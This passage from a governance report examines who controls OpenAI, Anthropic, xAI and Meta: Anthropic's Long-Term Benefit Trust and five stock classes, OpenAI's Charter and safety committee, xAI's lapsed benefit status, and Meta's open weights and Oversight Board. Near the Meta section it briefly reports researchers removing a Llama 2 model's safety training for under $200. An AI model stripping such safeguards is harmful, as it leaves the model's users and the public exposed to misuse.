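Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and says it casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the stronger rules. A less damning explanation is that SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so lawyers would advise promising as little as possible in it. The older framework is still in effect, and OpenAI's pause on Astra suggests that it has some influence inside the company. But the gap on internal models is serious, because the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased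 model during testing.

Bonta's lawsuit could make the broader promises riskier to break. He argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices. If the court agrees, a company that publishes a voluntary safety policy and then ignores it could be liable for misleading people, even when no law required the policy. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer.

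### The Charter and the newer principles

OpenAI also has two statements of principle, its Charter and a 2026 page titled "Our principles." OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June policy agenda that the five core principles on that page shape how it builds AI and takes part in public policy. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, with its stop-and-assist clause intact.

Only the Charter has any legal force. That force comes from the terms agreed with the attorneys general, and it is weaker in California's version. The newer page appeared after the agreements and is not part of them, so OpenAI can rewrite or delete it without anyone's permission. If the two conflict, an attorney general could at most hold OpenAI to the Charter.

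Even so, the newer page could matter more in practice if staff, politicians and journalists start judging OpenAI by it. That standard would be easier to meet, because the page commits OpenAI to less. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, as in a recent job advertisement. The actual mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The difference matters because a company whose purpose was to build AGI could hardly stop and help a rival build it first.

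### The annual report

OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission by early December 2026. If the year began when the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the report is more than a month late. OpenAI might argue that it can report by calendar year, or that it needs time after the year ends to write the report.

In September Not For Private Gain had set out eight topics for the report. Several concern the SSC: what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee has used its powers, what staff and money it has, when it learned about the incidents that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The other topics are how directors handle their duties to two boards, which directors count as independent and why, how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist clause, and how a stock market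 listing would affect the Foundation's control.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything about its technology. To show the scope of the committee's powers, it would only need to publish the relevant part of its contract with the Foundation and the board resolution behind it. But it does not have to, and a report about grants and medical research might satisfy the agreement without mentioning the committee. The public knows of the committee's two formal requests only because its chair testified in Musk's lawsuit.

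### Control after a stock market listing

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit business, and in October 2025 OpenAI said that the Foundation controls the new company. Neither is a promise about what will happen after a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its power over directors and that the SSC will keep its contractual rights.

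Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares. The SSC's position is harder to judge, because its right to approve safety decisions depends partly on a contract that outsiders have not seen.

A listing could still slightly weaken the Foundation's position, because its stake shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake may have fallen from 26% to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If votes follow holdings, the other shareholders would still need about 86% of the remaining shares to remove a director over the Foundation's objection, down from about 90%.

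Critics want Bonta to act before the listing, while OpenAI still has a strong reason to avoid a dispute with him. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him, in a letter described by the Economic Security Project, to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to assess whether its governance protects it from conflicts of interest. For the listing, American securities law would require OpenAI to tell investors who controls the company and to disclose its most important contracts, with penalties for false statements. OpenAI may also have to explain when a committee of the nonprofit can stop it from selling its newest model, since investors would want to know.

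## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, which started as a charity and later brought in investors, Anthropic started with investors and then gave people with no stake in its profits a growing say over its board. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

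Anthropic's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company reworked the legal design and looked for members. It announced the resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023.

### How the Trust works

The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds special stock, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees could at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, which meant by September 2027. Anthropic also created a board seat for its newer investors.

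The Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware allows. It serves a goal, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. Its goal is the same as the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit against its mission and the people it affects, not to pursue safety above all else.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about these appointments but don't have to follow their advice.

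Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would far outweigh the benefit. It must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elected, but it does not give them a veto.

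### The designers' case

Anthropic argued for the Trust by pointing out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, even at a public benefit corporation. It described the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that directors would answer to and that had nothing to gain from a higher share price.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to weigh in on rare decisions with very large consequences. Its examples were making sure managers had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if a competitor got to market first. The company did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually went together.

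The designers also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. Morley and his co-authors, who designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe the override as a failsafe that protects stockholders. It also addresses Fried and Reiter's concern that guardians of a mission may do too much. If trustees behaved like the directors of Ben & Jerry's, stockholders could use the override instead of spending years looking for a way around them.

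After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. Fortune (2026) later described a paper favoring Anthropic's model over OpenAI's, but also pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. The power that reassures investors should worry anyone who wants the trustees to be able to stand up to them.

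### Seats the Trust could fill and seats it filled

The trustees were slow to use their main power. They became entitled to a majority when the phase-in ended in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against source documents.

| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | Seats it had filled | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One of five | None | Anthropic announces the Trust |
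| May 2024 | At least one | One | The Trust appoints Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent |
| November 2024 | A majority | One | The phase-in ends |
| May 2025 | A majority | Two | The Trust appoints Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| February 2026 | A majority | Two or three | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins the board |
| April 2026 | Four of seven | Four, by Anthropic's count | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
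| May 2026 | Four of seven | Three | Kreps resigns |
| Early October 2026 | Four of seven | Three | Kreps's seat is still empty |

Anthropic kept its public promise about 17 months early. But if the November 2024 date is right, the Trust took about 17 months to fill seats it already had the right to fill, so people it had not chosen held most of the seats for longer than the rules required. The trustees may have struggled to find good candidates without ties to competitors, or they may have seen no need to hurry.

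It is also slightly unclear who made up the majority that Anthropic announced in April. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan account for three of the four directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that Liddell was the fourth, although Anthropic had not mentioned the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. Kingston later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister. If so, the Trust's majority depended on one of the company's founders.

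The later account by loops, which draws on the company's certificate of incorporation, makes it more likely that Liddell holds a Trust seat. In that account, holders of common stock fill two seats and elected the Amodeis, investors fill one and elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust fills four. Liddell's place is again inferred, since he is the only director left after the others are matched to seats.

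The Trust's majority lasted about five weeks. When Kreps left on 22 May, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. While the seat stayed empty, Dario Amodei and the other two directors elected by stockholders could win most votes even if the Trust's three directors opposed them. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

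### The trustees

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano. By October 2026 only Shah, the chair, remained a trustee, and Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

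For part of 2026 the Trust had three members: Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June. If trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen most of Anthropic's board. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October, which left one seat on the Trust empty, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

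Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the Trust was well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the danger of people losing control of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

This matters less than it would on a committee that reviews models, because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may do that well. But the trustees also have to recognise when a risk is serious enough to justify replacing a director, and for that they may depend on what Anthropic's own researchers tell them. The directors the Trust has chosen don't bring the missing expertise either, since they made their careers in software, entertainment and medicine.

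### What the trustees are known to have changed

The Trust has most clearly affected who sits on the board. Hastings became the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. People the Trust chose, or probably chose, therefore hold the positions closest to its purpose. But Anthropic might have picked similar people without a Trust, since many large companies would welcome the head of Novartis on their board.

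Evidence that the trustees affected a decision about a model is much weaker. An unnamed source has claimed that they encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos. "Encouraged" could mean that the trustees changed the managers' minds or agreed with a plan the managers already had. The trustees also hear about launches in advance, which gives them a chance to object, but nobody outside knows whether they have objected.

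Anthropic published its *Public Benefit Report* in 2026, although Delaware law only requires it to report to its stockholders on how it serves the public. The report sets out five aims: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and backing it with law, strengthening democracy, spreading prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. None of these aims is about how Anthropic makes its own decisions or who can stop it. Anything trustees say in a company's own report is also weaker evidence than a vote or a resignation, because the company decides what to print.

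As far as the public record shows, the trustees have not yet used their power when it was difficult to do so. They are not known to have refused anything that Anthropic's managers wanted, or to have removed a director. No trustee is known to have publicly opposed the company's largest change to the balance of power around the Trust, which it made while preparing to list its shares. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private.

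### The argument that the Trust was powerless

In 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, suggested that anyone who read the Trust's legal documents might immediately conclude that it had no real power. Anthropic had announced that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large it had to be. If two or three big investors could reach it together, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it.

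The post also argued that the trustees' job is to act against the interests of people with a lot of money at stake, which is hard even if everyone who drafted the documents meant well. OpenAI's board had just found that its legal powers were not enough to run the company.

Later disclosures gave the size of the required majority. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, and the site's entry on the following period puts it at 85%. At the 85% threshold, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have protected the Trust by withholding them.

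But another route relied on the founders' shares. The earlier version combined them with the shares of investors who held preferred stock, and the later version required 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The founders' consent could therefore replace a near-unanimous vote. This left the Trust more exposed to an agreement between founders and investors than the 85% figure suggests, though it was not at the mercy of a few investors, which was the concern raised in the post.

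Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026. According to loops, the new version had no provision that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published in early October. The company also had not published a separate voting agreement, which the Trust appears to be a party to and which might restrict whom the trustees can appoint.

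Morley and colleagues say that the company itself can take the trustees to court, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They mention no public official with a role like that of the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's charity. The people with the clearest right to enforce the Trust are therefore the ones it is meant to restrain. They would have good reason to sue trustees who gave up too much profit, but little reason to sue those who did nothing.

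### Five classes of stock

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for its listing on 1 June 2026. The final public version would have to tell investors, under threat of legal penalties, who controlled the company. In the first draft, control rested with the Trust. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven versions and found that a later draft added control through a special share for the founders.

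Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
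| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote lets them decide most questions that go to stockholders, such as shareholder proposals, and elect a minority of the directors. The Trust has no vote on those questions but elects the remaining directors, who are the majority. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, the founders and the Trust can together elect every director. Investors therefore no longer choose who fills the seat that Anthropic created in 2023 to represent them.

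Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, but their Class N shares have no voting rights. This removes one of the dangers people saw in 2024. Whatever class of stock they hold, though, they still have plenty of influence as suppliers, as Microsoft had at OpenAI.

Accounts of the prospectus differ on whether the Trust can fill all four of its seats freely or needs a board committee's consent for one of them. Anthropic states on the cover that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove directors who will form a majority. The word "generally" allows for an exception, and thezvi, who reviewed the filing in detail, describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. It seems safest to treat three of the seven board seats as the Trust's own and the fourth as conditional. If a committee can reject the Trust's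 candidate for that seat, the Trust can choose a majority of the board only with the committee's consent.

### The founders' share

Going by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in September 2026, roughly a tenth of the company. They could have lost every contested vote after the listing without Class F, which gives them a voting majority that new shares cannot dilute. They would keep that majority even if they gave away nearly all their stock, and each has pledged to donate 80% of theirs.

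Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A stockholders. Legal 500 describes this as leaving the tie-break to the public, which slightly overstates the public's role because the founders also vote their own Class A shares.

Class F has no fixed end date, but it ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. With only three left, any two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes. When Class F ends, Class E ends too, while the Trust's Class T share continues. Anthropic's board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. thezvi expects the Trust to run the company from that point, but the founders may stay for decades.

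Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A better argument than the founders' good character is that the arrangement rules out the kind of takeover behind Hart and Zingales's amoral drift, because nobody can buy control of Anthropic from its small stockholders while the founders hold Class F. Directors can also delay a profitable model without fearing that angry investors will vote them out.

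The founders' share does not, however, guard against pressure from the founders themselves. They run the company, hold stock worth a great deal even after their pledges, and believe that Anthropic has to stay at the front of the field to make AI safe. They could sincerely convince themselves to release a model that a more detached group would hold back. Unlike the founders, the trustees were financially disinterested, which is why Anthropic gave them their role in 2023.

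Anthropic also qualifies as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it listed in November. Exchanges normally use this term for a company in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Reuters attributed the status to the Trust's power over the board. Legal 500 linked it to the Class F share, which Anthropic planned to issue just before the offering so that the company would qualify from the first day.

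Controlled companies are exempt from having an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, so a founder helps choose the directors who are supposed to oversee her and her brother. If the Trust also needs this committee's consent to fill its fourth seat, the founders have a say over the Trust's majority as well as their own three seats.

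### Who can overrule the Trust now

Before the listing, stockholders could overrule the trustees by a very large majority or by the route that needed the founders' shares. The trustees could also change the Trust by agreement with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

The prospectus moves the power to overrule the trustees away from outside investors. According to thezvi, the founders can now overrule the trustees together with the employees, who vote through Class E. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Class A stockholders, who paid for their shares and may own most of the company, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, in the filing's words.

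This is an improvement because investors who want faster profits can no longer band together and abolish the Trust, which was one of the fears in 2024. Tying employees' votes to their donations is also clever. It gives the most votes to those who have pledged to give the most away, which addresses the concern in the Harvard note about employees with large shareholdings.

But it confirms the main suspicion of the 2024 post in a different form. People the trustees did not choose can still take away the trustees' power, and those people now include the managers whom the Trust's directors supervise. The founders cannot do it alone, so the Trust's independence depends on whether Anthropic's staff, in a dispute, would side with the trustees or with the people who hired them.

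According to the prospectus, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose if the Class T share ended up with somebody not bound by the mission. They would have the same wide discretion as the directors of any public benefit corporation.

### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks and should be removed, but the other founders disagreed. The trustees would have to take several steps to remove him, and someone could block them at most of these.

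1. The trustees would have to agree among themselves. With four in office, as in October 2026, they could split evenly. They would also need evidence, most of which the company holds. They have a right to ask for it, and managers could slow them down by arguing over the exceptions.
2. They would have to persuade their directors. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and Anthropic's prospectus denies it any authority over daily management or strategy. Directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement, so the trustees could not simply order them to vote for dismissal. With all seven seats full, four votes would be enough. With one of the Trust's seats empty, the vote could tie at three each. Amodei's conflict of interest should stop him from breaking that tie, but a tied motion still fails.
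3. If their directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. They would need candidates willing to take on Anthropic's founders in public. If the fourth seat does require a committee's consent, the committee could block the decisive appointment, and the unpublished voting agreement could contain other restrictions.
4. The new board could then dismiss Amodei by four votes to three. The Class F share would not help him at this stage, because hiring and dismissing a chief executive is the board's decision and not one for stockholders.
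5. The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the Trust. Delaware law normally requires a company's board to propose a change to the certificate of incorporation before stockholders vote on it, so directors loyal to the Trust might refuse to put one forward. That would not protect the trustees if the founders and employees could change the trust agreement directly. Once the Trust had lost its seats, the founders could elect a new board and bring Amodei back.

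Speed would matter a great deal. If the trustees had already filled every seat, chosen directors they had reason to trust and prepared a successor, they could finish the first four steps before the founders had organised a vote. If they had to fill an empty seat first, the founders would have weeks of warning. The board had a five-month vacancy in 2026, which did no visible harm but could have decided the outcome of such a dispute.

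Even if the trustees won the legal contest, the founders could leave and take staff with them. Anthropic would be more able to survive that than OpenAI was in 2023, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and has no pending share sale to rescue. But it also has far more at stake, including commitments to buy computing power that thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. Its suppliers would want to know very quickly who was in charge, and they would probably prefer the people they already dealt with.

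The employees would most likely decide the outcome. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they would have a formal vote, which would make it easier to restore a chief executive because they would not have to risk their jobs. Those who agreed with the trustees could also defend them without leaving the company, especially if the ballot were secret.

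## xAI's public benefit status and Meta's open models

Anthropic's founders share the choice of directors with the Trust and must agree among themselves before using their joint votes. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg don't need anyone's agreement, because Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI, and Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Both men still made promises about AI. Musk registered xAI as a company with a duty to society, and Zuckerberg gave Meta's models away, partly, he said, to stop a few companies from holding too much power.

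### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's online business register, shows that xAI was formed on 9 March 2023. Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. The Decoder quoted its purpose, which was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This wording does not mention AI and comes almost unchanged from Nevada's statute, which gives every benefit corporation the same purpose.

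The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* imposes duties much like Delaware's. Directors must consider the community and the environment, among other things, but they normally decide how much each one matters. The public cannot sue to enforce these duties. A director or a large enough shareholder can, but a court cannot make the company pay damages for failing to benefit society.

Nevada has stricter reporting rules than Delaware. A benefit corporation there must send its shareholders a report every year and post it on its website. The report must measure the company against a standard developed by an independent organisation. The directors must also state whether they think the company failed in its purpose, but nobody outside the company has to check their answer.

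xAI delivered no such reports, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC. It may have missed only one. If its financial year ended in December, the first report was due by 29 April 2024, and TipRanks says that xAI had given up its benefit status by 9 May.

Hardly anyone outside xAI noticed for over a year that it was no longer a public benefit corporation. Musk was by then suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and both sides described xAI wrongly in court. OpenAI (2025) called it a public benefit corporation in April 2025, although pointing out the change would have helped OpenAI. Musk's lawyers also called it one a month later in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). They had copied most of the text from an earlier version, but that version was also written after the change. CNBC eventually found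 the change in Nevada's public records.

xAI's main shareholders presumably knew, because Nevada law requires two-thirds of every class of shares to approve such a change, including shares that normally have no vote. This is a higher bar than Delaware's simple majority, and it made no visible difference. No shareholder is known to have objected.

Keeping the status might not have changed much either. According to MediaPost, a month after dropping it, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, without the pollution controls that it and its supplier had initially promised. The directors of a benefit corporation would have had to consider the effect on local air, but could still have approved the turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, took legal action under the Clean Air Act, which applies whatever a company's legal form. The clearest loss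 was the annual report, in which the directors would have had to say publicly whether they thought xAI was doing good.

At the trial in 2026, Musk testified that xAI was a for-profit business and had not open-sourced its newest models, Piedmont Exedra reported. When asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, he said he had formed one, OpenAI. He also said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had this problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He made this admission under oath and it hurt his case, so it is good evidence of what he believes.

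### Musk's votes at SpaceX

xAI bought Musk's social media company, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. TipRanks reports that the company did not restore its benefit status after the first merger. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and it listed its shares in June 2026.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of stock that the company would have after its listing. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate group. Musk controls the Class B vote, so he can choose that majority, and he can elect the remaining directors too as long as he has most of the votes overall.

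Musk has far more votes than he needs. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share at 85.1% when SpaceX published its prospectus in May. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* put his expected share after the listing at about 82%. In a letter that Fortune (2026) described, a group of investors said he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, and complained that shareholders would carry most of the economic risk with no say in how he ran the company.

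Under the most unusual term, only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so removing him would require his own vote. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because a board usually keeps the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors lack that power, which OpenAI's directors used in 2023, though they had to reverse their decision within days.

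Investors had little leverage to change these terms. Three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors warned SpaceX in a letter that buyers of Class A stock would have "little or no voice" (CII, 2026). Whitehead points out that under a new Nasdaq rule, a very large company can join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, down from three months. Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares whatever the voting terms, which weakens the position of fund managers who might have held out for better ones.

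In early 2024, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him as wanting "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". He has more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX, where nobody can overturn him.

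The best argument for the Anthropic founders' special share also applies to Musk: shareholders could not vote him out for shelving a dangerous but profitable model. But Anthropic's founders work under a written public purpose and alongside directors the Trust chose, whereas xAI has given up its written purpose and SpaceX has no equivalent of the Trust. Musk also has some leverage over Anthropic, which, according to Axios, has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

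### What Meta gives away with a model

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 60% of its votes, according to the same 2026 article on Musk's plan. He has never offered to share that control, but he did offer to share Meta's technology by publishing the weights of its Llama models. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model uses to turn a question into an answer.

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples to change how it behaves. Meta cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded Llama or withdraw an old model from them, the way OpenAI can with ChatGPT customers.

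Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open models in July 2024, in an essay published with Llama 3.1. He argued that they would help ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also acknowledged that releasing them served Meta's own interests. Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and he did not want it to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps.

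Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama, which ruled out its largest competitors, and a usage policy banned military applications, among others. Meta had no practical way to enforce the policy on people whose use it could not monitor. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

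Publishing the weights lets outsiders adapt Meta's models, but it gives them no say over the next model's data, abilities or safeguards, or over whether Meta will publish it. Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and hardly any of the people who downloaded it could have done the same.

Zuckerberg was more guarded in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", writing that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was only a partial change of position, since he had told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, and kept its weights private. In August it released Muse Glimmer with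 open weights.

Safety and money could each explain the difference between the two. Meta was spending far more on AI by 2026 than in 2024, which gave it more reason to keep its best work from competitors. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more, because Zuckerberg makes the decision and has never committed to criteria for it. He can therefore end the policy of releasing models whenever he wants, although each release is about as permanent as any promise in this field.

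The main safety objection to open weights is that a developer can't recall them if releasing them proves to be a mistake. In 2023, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block an account or fix a fault for every user at once.

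Zuckerberg replied in 2024 that well-resourced institutions with open models could keep small bad actors in check, and that closed models would not stop rival states, which could steal them. The first point was reasonable for models that gave people little more information than a search engine. It is much weaker for a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, because an attacker needs only one flaw and defenders may take months to fix theirs. On the second point, theft by a government is bad, but it gives far fewer people access to the model than publishing it does.

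The objection also has a drawback that its supporters should admit. Keeping a dangerous model from people who might misuse it means somebody has to decide who gets access, and at Meta that would be Zuckerberg.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has handed some real decisions to outsiders, though not about AI models. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in October 2020, reviews what Facebook and Instagram take down or leave up. Its members include judges, journalists, academics and former politicians. (Meta has also held public forums about AI, which gave advice and had no such power.)

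Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Where it can, it also applies each ruling to identical posts in the same context. Meta has to respond publicly to the board's broader policy advice but does not have to follow it.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Meta cannot take the money back or dismiss members over their rulings, but it can decline to pay more when the money runs out, so the board still depends on Meta in the long run.

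The board has changed some of Meta's decisions. In May 2021 it upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the suspension could not be open-ended, and Meta changed it to two years. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed it, though this angered his government. The board also advised Meta to suspend his accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined.

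By the board's own count, Meta has carried out, or made progress on, about three-quarters of the more than 300 recommendations it has received. That is a good record for advice that Meta is free to ignore, but the figure gives requests to clarify a rule the same weight as requests to change one. Some of the advice did matter. In February 2024 the board called Meta's rule on manipulated video incoherent, and Meta then agreed to label a much wider range of AI-generated content.

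On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people. It did not need the Oversight Board's consent, which made the limits of the board's power obvious. The board at first welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. In April it said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

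In the same set of decisions, the board ordered Meta to take down three posts from the 2024 riots in Britain that encouraged violence against Muslims and migrants. It let Meta leave up two videos that critics considered abusive towards transgender people. Meta had to comply with the ruling on each post, but the new rules, which apply to billions of other posts, stayed in force.

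## Asking the public to set rules for AI models

AI developers write the rules for what their models will say. They decide, for example, whether a chatbot will draft a campaign leaflet, give medical advice or criticise a politician. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to take down a post, but no outside body has similar power over what an AI model says. Some developers have said they should not set these rules alone.

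In 2016, Altman described the most ambitious alternative, telling The New Yorker that OpenAI hoped to let people in "wide swaths of the world" elect the members of a new board that would govern AI. Louise Liebeskind quotes the remark in *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* (The New Atlantis, 2023) and adds that Altman said he would resent the people in charge of AI if he weren't one of them. OpenAI has never set up such a board.

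OpenAI's promises in 2023 were vaguer about who would decide. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, Altman wrote that the governance of AGI should be "widely and fairly shared" and that major decisions needed public consultation. In May he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". Bounds are the limits that no user can override, and defaults are how a system behaves unless a user asks for something else. The three admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for deciding these.

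They also wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". This was a bigger promise, because it covers whether to release a model at all. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later consulted the public, they mostly asked how a model should behave.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

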